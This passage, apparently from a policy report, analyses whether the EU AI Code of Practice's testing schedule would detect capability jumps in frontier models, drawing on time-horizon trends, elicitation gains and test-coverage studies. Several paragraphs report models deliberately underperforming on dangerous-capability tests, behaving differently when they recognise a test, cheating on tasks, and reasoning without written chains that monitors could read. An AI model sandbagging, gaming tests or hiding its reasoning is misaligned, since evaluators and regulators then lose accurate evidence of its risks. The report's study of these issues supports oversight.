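| 2025 up to August, ryan_greenblatt | 135 days | 2.5-fold |
| Since 2024, METR's old tasks | 109 days | 3.2-fold |
| Since 2024, METR's new tasks | 89 days | 4.1-fold |

These figures describe the best model available at each date. An unchanged model doesn't double its horizon every three months, but a company that keeps upgrading its model may well match the trend.

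The growth rate is more reliable than the time horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data and allowed for uncertainty in how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation. A plausible systematic error in the human times would make every horizon too long or too short by a factor of 2.3, but it would have little effect on the growth rate because it affects old and new models alike.

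Doubling a model's time horizon doesn't always mean the same gain in ability, though. Using data on 228 tasks and 26 AI models, Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are nearly equally difficult for AI. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

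METR is also running out of hard tasks. It considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable, and it had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and relied on estimates for the rest. In November 2026 it published a broader update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities for AI research are getting harder to measure.

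### Tests and real work

METR's tasks are self-contained and software can score them, but real work is messier. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from METR's measurements with data from inside OpenAI and Google. At 80 per cent reliability, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolation implied.

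That is a good reason not to read a 16-hour horizon as two days of an employee's work. It is a weaker reason to expect little change between assessments, because OpenAI's own figures for real work also rose quickly. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the estimated share of two-to-four-hour research tasks that its agents completed unaided doubled from 23 per cent in March to 46 per cent in October.

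Staff choose which tasks to give the agents, so the two months may not be comparable. The true gain was larger than the measured gain if staff assigned harder work as their trust grew, and smaller if they learned which tasks suited the agents. The average also covers very different kinds of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that in October the agents succeeded at 79 per cent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 per cent of complex coding tasks for the software that runs models. A company could therefore see little change in one skill while another improved sharply.

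### A model ahead of the trend

Mythos Preview is the best-documented recent case of a model that scored above the trend. Epoch AI combined about 15 hacking benchmarks into one index and fitted a straight line to the best scores since early 2025. The model's score in April 2026 was about seven months ahead of that line, with a wide 90 per cent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

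Individual tests show the same trend. In one benchmark of complete attacks, Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded in 16.6 per cent of runs, Mythos Preview in 29.2 per cent and its successor, Mythos 5, in 36.7 per cent. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* found continued improvement on short hacking challenges and significant improvement on simulated attacks with many steps. A model that had become somewhat more reliable at each step would be expected to show roughly this pattern.

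In AISI's simulated attack on a cooling tower, Mythos Preview succeeded in three of ten attempts, and every other model failed all ten. So few attempts are weak evidence on their own. If Mythos Preview and one rival were equally good and had three successes between them in 20 attempts, Mythos Preview would have all three about one time in ten. Luck is a less likely explanation because several other models failed, but Epoch's case for a jump depends much more on the combined index.

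There was a clear jump in how well the model exploited known flaws, but Epoch could not establish how much better the model was at finding new ones.

Progress in general capabilities has also sped up. Since April 2024, the best score on Epoch AI's index of overall capability has grown about 90 per cent faster than before. This acceleration roughly coincides with the rise of reasoning models and the greater emphasis on reinforcement learning.

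### Could progress speed up further?

AI models now help build their successors, so capabilities may come to advance more between two assessments than they did before. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot experiment that tried to measure this help. Participants had eight hours to make a fine-tuning script run faster, using one of two randomly assigned Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. The Fable 5 group took about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

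That result comes from one small task, and researchers also have to wait for chips and for training runs to finish, so a company with Fable 5 doesn't necessarily build models 1.8 times as fast.

Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reports METR's finding that Anthropic as a whole was developing its AI about twice as quickly as a year earlier. At that rate, six months would bring as much progress as a year did before. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, which makes the finding hard for outsiders to check. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had more than one plausible interpretation.

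Companies' best models are also ahead of the ones outsiders can test. In December, Anthropic published results for internal models from August, September and November 2026. The November model was well ahead of Fable 5.2, the company's strongest released model, according to a Chinese report on the figures, 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

### Gains after release, without retraining

A company or its customers can get more out of a model without changing its parameters at all. Davidson's team gave an early account of how much more. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, reviewed five kinds of improvement:

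- tools, such as a web browser;
- prompting methods, such as asking the model to reason step by step;
- scaffolding;
- selection, in which the model produces several answers and software picks the best;
- better data for a short round of fine-tuning.

The last of these does change the parameters, but fine-tuning typically cost less than 1 per cent of the original training.

Davidson and colleagues compared these different methods by estimating how many times as much training compute would have produced the same improvement, which they called the compute-equivalent gain. If a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations performs as well with a new tool as a model trained with 15 × 10²⁵ operations does without it, the gain is 5. Most of the methods they surveyed had gains above 5, and some had gains above 20.

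Those numbers came from other people's published results on various benchmarks, and a method that helps with one kind of task may not help with another. They are also old. Developers now train models to reason at length and use tools, so a simple scaffold probably adds less than it did in 2023.

Newer measurements still show the gains. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a model can work out the rules of unfamiliar, game-like environments. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 per cent on the standard setup and 100 per cent on one adapted to OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize, the test's organiser (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, 2026). Anyone who saw only the first score would have underestimated what the model could do.

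OpenAI describes two settings that raised the score of the earlier GPT-5.6 on the same test. One let the model keep its previous reasoning, and the other condensed long histories. Such settings probably help most on long tasks, where a model otherwise loses track of what it has already tried. A puzzle score is poor evidence of how much they help with other work, such as hacking or biology.

More inference compute can make a model better at hacking. In *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (2026), AISI tested models on simulated network attacks. Raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens per attempt improved results by up to 59 per cent, with no sign of a plateau. A user can get this gain without technical skill by allowing the model more tokens.

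Elicitation, meaning the software and effort around a model, makes so much difference that forecasters now have to allow for it. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) used past results to check six ways of predicting agents' test scores. It then forecast how well agents would do at the start of 2026 on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real programming problems. The forecast was 54 per cent with little elicitation and 87 per cent for the best agents, so the researchers expected elicitation to make a difference of 33 percentage points.

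Gains after release can also arrive much faster than gains from training. A training run takes weeks or months, so a developer has some idea of when the next model will be ready. A new setting takes effect as soon as someone switches it on, and a published scaffold works for everyone who downloads it. Davidson and colleagues expected such improvements to be hard to govern because so many people can make them.

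### Why training compute is a weaker guide than it was

For years, the amount of computation used to train a model was a fair guide to its capabilities. Kaplan now credits most of the recent growth in capabilities to improvements in algorithms, which here include model designs, training methods and data.

Anthropic has also disclosed that it used less computation than many people assumed. According to 凤凰网, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the company trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including models that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and often far fewer. Most of these models therefore used less than ten times the Act's threshold of 10²⁵ operations, and some may not have exceeded it. Two models in that range can differ greatly in capability but little in compute.

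Better algorithms also lower the amount of computation that a given capability requires. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, the computation needed to match a model that took 10²⁵ operations falls as follows:

| Time since the original model | Operations needed to match it |
|---|---|
| Six months | 4.1 × 10²⁴ |
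| One year | 1.7 × 10²⁴ |
| Two years | 2.8 × 10²³ |

A developer that repeats a training run of the same size six months later gets a model as good as one that would have needed about 2.4 times as much computation six months earlier. This estimate is an average over many models, and a single new method could improve efficiency by much more or much less.

Kaplan calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, since developers need it to run the experiments that lead to better algorithms. A company's total computing power may therefore be a better guide than the size of any one training run to how fast its models will improve.

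Pre-training loss is a possible alternative, because it reflects better algorithms as well as more computation. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers use it to set common limits, alongside other measurements. They would not cross a limit until they were good enough at understanding and monitoring their models. Kaplan welcomed the idea but had three objections, which oaoage summarises:

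- Loss does not capture gains from reinforcement learning.
- A developer can shift the number through choices about training or the format of the evaluation.
- A limit on loss could push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous.

The Claude Sonnet figures support the first objection, because the index rose from 130 to 140 even though the three models had nearly the same loss. Kaplan would combine several measures, including overall capability, a model's ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

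### Real growth or earlier under-measurement?

When a score rises between two assessments, the model may have improved, or the first test may have missed some of what it could do. The simplest way to find out which is to run the new test on the old model.

Suppose a model scored 42 in January, and its successor scores 60 in July with better prompts and a new scaffold. The company reruns the January model with the July setup, and it scores 52. The new setup accounts for 10 of the 18 points, and the new model for the other 8. If the better prompts and scaffold already existed in January, the first assessment underestimated the old model by 10 points, and an attacker could have used the better setup at the time. If someone developed them in the spring, the 10 points reflect a real change in what people can do with the old model.

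A test that is too easy can also hide growth in a model's capabilities. GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview looked alike at first because both scored close to the maximum on several of the benchmarks used to compare them. Newer, harder tests revealed a large gap, which a company that kept using the old tests would have discovered late.

Higher spending on a model can easily look like greater capability, as Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic supplied Mythos Preview, shows. Epoch found that the number of serious software flaws reported by 21 large organisations was 142 per cent above the 2025 level in April and 262 per cent above it in May. But Anthropic had also committed up to $100 million in credits for using the model, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding. AISLE, a start-up, reported that even some small open models could recognise several of the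 flaws Anthropic had presented as examples. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl, a heavily checked piece of software on which developers had reportedly already used several AI tools. Much of the ability to find flaws may therefore have existed before April, without anyone having paid to use it on that scale.

Assessments are less reliable if models perform differently when they recognise a test. *AI Sandbagging* (van der Weij, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024) showed that a prompt was enough to make GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus do badly on tests of dangerous knowledge while still doing well on general ones. The researchers had asked for this behaviour, so the result is evidence that models can underperform selectively, but not that they do so unprompted.

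Recognising that it is being tested can affect how a model behaves as well as how it scores. The newer Claude models that attacked less than Mythos 5 in recreations of AISI's exercise also wrote more often that they were being tested.

Evaluators have looked for deliberate underperformance mainly by reading what models write while they reason. For GPT-5, METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes how an AI review of the model's reasoning helped METR conclude that strategic underperformance was unlikely. The review also found many cases of cheating. METR also had OpenAI's answers to a checklist of questions about whether the results could be misleading. It expected that keeping this approach useful for more capable models would take considerable further work.

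The method is less informative if a model can solve a problem without writing down its reasoning. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, from September 2026, estimated that the longest tasks Astra could do this way would probably take a person 15 to 40 minutes, though anything from 8 minutes to an hour was plausible. Using data up to April 2026, the same researchers had forecast that models could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. Within five months, Astra had probably passed 7 minutes and may also have passed 30.

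## Would the trigger points catch a capability jump?

A capability jump is a rise in capability large enough to change a risk decision and faster than the provider expected. During training, a provider with closely spaced trigger points would probably catch many jumps within days or weeks. Jumps after release are harder to catch, because the provider may not realise anything has changed. If only the six-month report reveals a jump, the AI Office may not learn of it until about 30 weeks after it happened.

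These estimates assume that the tests work. If a light test can't detect a dangerous skill, running it more often won't help, and there is some evidence that quick tests miss a lot.

### Four kinds of jump

The relevant rules are mainly in Measures 1.2, 3.5 and 7.6 of the chapter published on the European Commission's Code page. The delays below are estimates, because the Code sets few deadlines.

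| When the jump happens | What would detect it | How late | What the provider decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between two trigger points during training | The next light test | Up to the whole gap between tests | Where the trigger points fall, and how to respond to a higher score |
| Between the last test and release | A repeat of the automated tests on the version going out | No delay if the provider repeats them, otherwise possibly months | Whether its earlier results still apply |
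| After release, through the provider's own change | Tests before customers get the change | No delay if the provider considers the change material, otherwise up to about 30 weeks | Whether the change is material |
| After release, through what others do | Monitoring, outside researchers or an incident | Perhaps seven to 16 weeks if someone publishes the method, much longer if nobody does | How hard to look, and how long to take over the assessment |

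If a jump occurred on day 51 of the 100-day training run in the earlier example, a provider that tests at each doubling of computation would discover it seven weeks later, while one that tests after each tenth of the run would discover it in nine days. Until it discovered the jump, the provider might keep its security and staff access at levels meant for a weaker model. The AI Office would normally find out from the Model Report at release, because providers don't have to send it the results of light tests unless it asks.

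A model can also improve substantially late in development. Claude Mythos Preview gained roughly four months' worth of progress after an early checkpoint. In the earlier hacking example, that much progress before release would use up 6 of the 9 points the provider had allowed for improvement. Repeating the automated tests might not reveal this, because distinguishing a 6-point rise from chance requires about 500 tasks in each sample.

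After release, a provider will usually rely on a light test to judge whether an upgrade is material. If that test misses a jump in capability, customers get the upgrade without a full assessment, and the AI Office is not notified.

Suppose someone other than the provider, such as a research group, publishes a scaffold that makes the model much better at hacking. The provider might notice within two weeks, take one to three months to assess the change, and use the five business days allowed for sending its report to the AI Office. The report would then arrive seven to 16 weeks after the scaffold was published. Criminals who discover the same method have no reason to publish it, so the provider may learn of it only from an attack. The AI Office would find out fastest in that case, because the provider would have five days to report a serious breach.

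### How late can the six-month report be?

Suppose that a provider takes a snapshot of its model, evaluates it for four weeks and sends the AI Office a Model Report. The day after the snapshot, it switches on a setting that it wrongly thinks is harmless, and the model becomes much more capable. If nothing else reveals the jump, the AI Office learns of it after

D = T + E + L,

where T is the interval between reports, E the time the evaluation takes and L any delay in delivering the report. With T = 26 weeks, E = 4 and L = 0, the delay is 30 weeks. It is 33 weeks if the AI Office allows the provider an extra 15 business days, although the provider would still have to send an interim report after 30 weeks explaining why it accepts the risks.

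Under these assumptions, if the jump is equally likely at any time between two snapshots, the delay ranges from 4 to 30 weeks and averages 17. Some evaluations take longer. In the earlier release calendar for 2027, eight weeks pass between the start of the evaluations and the Model Report, which would make the longest delay 34 weeks. The provider could also skip the report if it wrongly believed that the model had not changed, or if it was about to release a more capable one.

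Capabilities can grow a good deal in that time. If they double every d days, they grow by a factor of 2^(D/d) over a delay of D days. The table applies this to three estimates of how fast the best models' time horizons double:

| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth in 30 weeks | Growth in 33 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, since 2024 | 89 days | 5.1-fold | 6.0-fold |
| *WeirdML Time Horizons*, 2023 to 2026 | 146 days | 2.7-fold | 3.0-fold |
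| METR, 2019 to 2025 | 210 days | 2.0-fold | 2.1-fold |

The most recent figure is from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). *WeirdML Time Horizons* cross-checks it on a different benchmark, where the horizon rose from about 24 minutes for GPT-4 to about 38 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a doubling time of 4.8 months (95 per cent confidence interval 3.8 to 5.8 months).

The growth factors are illustrative, and a model that gains only from other people's tools would probably improve less. The pace may also fall, as *METR time horizons now 10x year* predicts it will in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of companies' computing budgets. But even at the slowest rate in the table, the best models' horizons double in 30 weeks, and a jump would add to that growth.

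### Does testing more often help?

Suppose, again for illustration, that each light test has a 60 per cent chance of catching a dangerous capability. If the tests are independent, four of them all miss it with probability

0.4⁴ ≈ 2.6 per cent.

If all four have the same blind spot, the chance of a miss stays at 40 per cent. This could happen if a provider ran the same set of questions four times and none of them required the dangerous skill.

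Real tests probably fall somewhere in between. Let s be the chance that a shared blind spot hides the capability from every test, and q the chance that a single test misses it when there is no such blind spot. Then n tests all miss it with probability

s + (1 − s) × qⁿ.

With s = 20 per cent and q = 25 per cent, one test still misses the capability 40 per cent of the time, as before, but further tests soon stop helping:

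| Number of tests | Independent tests | Partly shared blind spot | Fully shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| 2 | 16% | 25% | 40% |
| 4 | 2.6% | 20% | 40% |
| 8 | 0.07% | 20% | 40% |

In the middle case, a fifth test is almost useless unless it differs from the other four. A provider would gain more from a new kind of task, a different team of testers or better elicitation, any of which might reduce s.

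Better elicitation can include allowing a model more attempts at a task. According to the Future of Life Institute's comparison of developers' practices, OpenAI allowed GPT-5 12 attempts at some hacking challenges and Google allowed Gemini 2.5 Pro 10 to 50. A model that solves a task in 5 per cent of single attempts looks almost harmless in a light test with one attempt per task, but with 50 attempts it would have a 92 per cent chance of solving the task at least once. The institute found no mention of elicitation methods in the public documents for five other developers' models, including xAI's Grok 4, so outsiders can't tell whether those companies used any.

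### What quick tests leave out

Public benchmarks are the easiest light tests to run, because anyone can download and score them. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) examined how much of the Code's list of dangerous capabilities and tendencies such benchmarks cover. It used an AI model to classify 194,955 questions from six well-known benchmarks by what they tested. On a sample of 597 questions, the model's classifications agreed well with those of human experts.

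The classifier found over 100,000 questions related to a model's tendency to make things up, but 31 on offensive hacking, 17 on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and 5 on autonomy. It found none on evading human oversight, self-replication or automating AI research. A provider that used only these six benchmarks at its trigger points would not be testing for most of what the Code calls loss of control.

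The choice of benchmarks partly explains this result. Four of the six mainly test knowledge, reasoning or common sense, and Prandi and colleagues left out coding benchmarks and SecureBio, a biology test that OpenAI and Anthropic had both used. They acknowledge that companies also run confidential evaluations with specialists such as METR. So although the study is good evidence against relying on general benchmarks, it is not evidence that providers rely on them.

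A model's score depends on how a test is worded as well as on what it covers. In *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) built an index from 1,188 items in 19 safety benchmarks and applied it to 18 models. They changed each item's wording, tone or framing, or asked the model to reconsider its answer, and also embedded the item in a realistic work scenario. They scored each model by its average over these conditions and by its worst result on each item. The worst-case scores were about 15 to 37 points lower than the averages. Claude Sonnet 5 fell from 88 to 73, and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct from 72 to 36.

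Some of that fall is automatic, because the worst of several results can't be better than their average. A model that responds safely 90 per cent of the time in each of five independent conditions averages 90 per cent, but it responds safely in all five only 0.9⁵ ≈ 59 per cent of the time. The score falls by 31 points even though no condition is harder than another. The lower figure is still more relevant for misuse, because an attacker can keep rewording a request until one version works.

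The scenarios give clearer evidence that a quick test can mislead. On the original questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 87 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 72. In the scenarios, Claude's score rose to 93 and DeepSeek's fell to 52, so the gap between them grew from 15 points to about 42.

A human rater judged that 83 per cent of a sample of the changed items still tested the same harm as the original, so a few of the differences may come from items that no longer did. The index measures whether models behave safely, not what they are capable of, so it is most relevant to light tests of safeguards and propensities. A hacking test may be just as sensitive to wording, but Emmerson and colleagues didn't test that.

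### Capability-based triggers

A provider could run a deeper test whenever a benchmark score rises by a set amount, as the Code already allows. This would catch gains that a compute trigger misses.

*The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025), a study for the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, recommends a related "dual-trigger" framework based on both a model's general capabilities and its demonstrated tendency to cause specific harms. All models would first go through inexpensive capability tests and a check for signs of manipulation or loss of control. Models above a capability threshold, and those meant for high-risk uses, would then face more rigorous safety tests.

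The proposal is an outside expert's opinion, not the Commission's, and concerns which models the EU should class as having systemic risk. The idea could also apply to when models are assessed, with a rise on either measure prompting a deeper assessment. This dual trigger would catch a model that had become more likely to deceive people without scoring higher on capability tests.

One objection is that the provider has to test the model to find out whether it has reached the trigger, so a capability trigger can't replace a testing schedule. Vanschoren also warns that safety benchmarks are immature, especially for manipulation and loss of control, and can be costly. Companies may game them, and fixed tests become obsolete as models improve. Vanschoren suggests that authorities update safety benchmarks every six months, as has been recommended for capability benchmarks, but scores from before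 and after an update would then be hard to compare.

### Fixed maximum intervals

The Code could set a maximum gap between assessments. If the interval between reports fell from 26 weeks to 13, the longest delay would fall from 30 weeks to 17. Shortening the evaluation from four weeks to two instead would reduce the longest delay only to 28 weeks.

More frequent full assessments would take a lot of time. Four a year, at 20 business days each, would take 80 of roughly 250 business days for every model the rule covered. Industry critics of an earlier draft objected even to six-monthly reports, arguing that they aren't tied to risk and take safety staff away from other work. That objection has some force for a model that hasn't changed, but less for the frequently upgraded models that worry regulators most.

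Setting a maximum gap only between light tests would cost far less. If a provider tested its released model every four weeks and got results within a day, it would learn of a detectable jump in about a month. If the full assessment then took one to three months and delivery took a week, the AI Office would have the new report within nine to 18 weeks of the jump. As with any legal minimum, companies might do no more than the rule requires.

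### Testing before internal use

Requiring a test before staff start using a new model would cover months in which the Code sets no date for a full assessment. It would also help catch capability jumps between the last test and release, because the provider would have an earlier result to compare against.

A new rule in the Code might not reach models a company never releases, because the Act may not cover them. A rule requiring a full evaluation of every checkpoint would also stop researchers' work, since they use many checkpoints a day. A workable rule would probably apply only when access widens beyond the team training the model, or when the model gets new tools or control over important systems.

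Testing can be dangerous, as the break-in at Hugging Face showed. A rule that only required more testing before internal use could increase the risk it was meant to reduce. The rule would also need to require developers to isolate and monitor the tests, and perhaps to start with tasks that need no network access.

### Continuous automated testing

Software could test every checkpoint during training and run the same tests every day after release. In the 100-day example, this would reduce the gap between tests from as much as 50 days to one.

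The main cost may be false alarms. Suppose that each daily test has a 1 per cent chance of wrongly indicating a dangerous capability. Over 100 independent tests, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63 per cent.

If each alarm led to a four-week evaluation, staff would soon want to raise the threshold. They could instead require two alarms in a row, which would cut the chance of a false alarm over the whole run to about 1 per cent. But a weak test might then take several more days to confirm a real jump, or miss it.

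Testing daily also doesn't help if every test misses the same capability. It could even create such a gap, because developers who see the same scores every day may adjust the training until those scores look good. Keeping some tests away from the training team would help, as would tests by outside evaluators, who are likely to miss different things. In July 2026 the Commission presented a plan to build an EU capacity to evaluate advanced models, according to MLex's *EU Action Plan on Cybersecurity, AI sets out model evaluations* (2026). It could complement providers' own tests, but it would take time to build and couldn't test every checkpoint.

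### Wider safety margins

If the AI Office may learn of a change only after 30 weeks, the safety margin should arguably cover that whole period. In the hacking example, 30 weeks of expected improvement would bring the total to about 58, still below the tier at 60.

That margin covers only expected growth. A jump equal to seven months of growth, like that of Mythos Preview, would add another 10.5 points at 1.5 points a month and take the total to about 69, well inside the tier. To allow for such a jump, the provider would have to treat any model scoring above about 33 as having reached the tier.

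Many of those models would never make the jump, and their customers would face restrictions for no benefit. Companies might also respond by defining the tier at a higher score, which would cancel out the wider margin.

Forecasts don't make it easy to choose the right margin. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* reports an earlier forecast that the best model's time horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of 2026. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, only two and a half months after Opus 4.5, already had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours. The piece doesn't take that number literally, because there are few very long tasks and people have often only guessed how long they take. But a provider setting a margin has to rely on the same kind of evidence.

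### The case for the present design

Proportionality is a binding principle of EU law, and the Code's recitals apply it to the assessment of systemic risk. Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026), in *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*, explain what it could mean for tests of AI models. Several of them work at the AI Office or the Joint Research Centre, though they write in a personal capacity. To be proportionate, a required evaluation must be:

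- suitable, meaning that it provides at least a minimum of useful information about the risk;
- necessary, meaning that no less burdensome evaluation would be equally effective;
- balanced, meaning that its burden doesn't clearly outweigh its benefit.

They recommend starting with cheap tests and moving to more demanding ones if the results are inconclusive or suggest a higher risk, and they link this to the light tests in Measure 1.2. Their example is an attacker who uses a model to find unknown flaws in open-source software. HonestCyberEval, a cheap test, shows the model the parts of the code that contain deliberately inserted flaws. A model that fails even with that help is unlikely to succeed in a real attack. Success is only weak evidence of danger, because a real attacker would first have to find the right part of the code. The regulator could then require BountyBench, which is closer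 to how security experts work, or CyberGym, which covers many more flaws but appears to cost the most.

Running a full evaluation only when a quick test shows a need for it can save a lot of time. Suppose that a quick test takes two days, a full evaluation takes 20, and one quick test in ten leads to a full evaluation. The average is 2 + 0.1 × 20 = 4 days, a fifth of the time a full evaluation takes. A provider can then test five times as often in the same total time.

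This approach works only if failing the cheap test is good evidence that the model lacks the skill, which it may not be for a half-trained checkpoint or a model that underperforms on purpose. Mougan and colleagues say that a test must be sensitive enough to detect meaningful changes. A test so hard that every model scores zero gives no warning as models approach the dangerous level. They also concede that researchers have no settled way to compare how informative two evaluations are or to weigh that information against the burden. This makes it hard to prove that a stricter schedule would be disproportionate, or that the present one is adequate.

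The burden a company can reasonably be asked to bear depends partly on its size and on how far its constraints are "self-inflicted". A company that runs short of testing time because it moved up its own launch would have a weak complaint.

Flexibility is the other main argument for letting providers choose. The Code's recitals recognise alternative methods that achieve equal or better safety more efficiently, so a provider could replace occasional tests with continuous ones without waiting for the EU to amend the text. Fixed numbers can also become outdated quickly. When the drafters finished the Code in July 2025, METR's published doubling time was about seven months. At the newer figure of 89 days, a provider would have to report every 11 weeks to limit growth between reports to what the drafters could have expected.

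That calculation supports flexibility, but it also suggests that the Code's one fixed interval for reports is now too long for a provider that keeps pace with the frontier. The drafting chairs anticipated part of the problem and recommended allowing emergency updates in rare cases, in their statement in the Future of Life Institute's online edition of the Code. They also wanted a foresight unit at the AI Office, because nobody there was responsible for following frontier developments and working out what they meant for the Office's work.

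Proportionality and cost are good reasons not to require a full assessment every few weeks. They are much weaker reasons not to set a maximum time between light tests, which cost little and can show when a full assessment is worth the expense.
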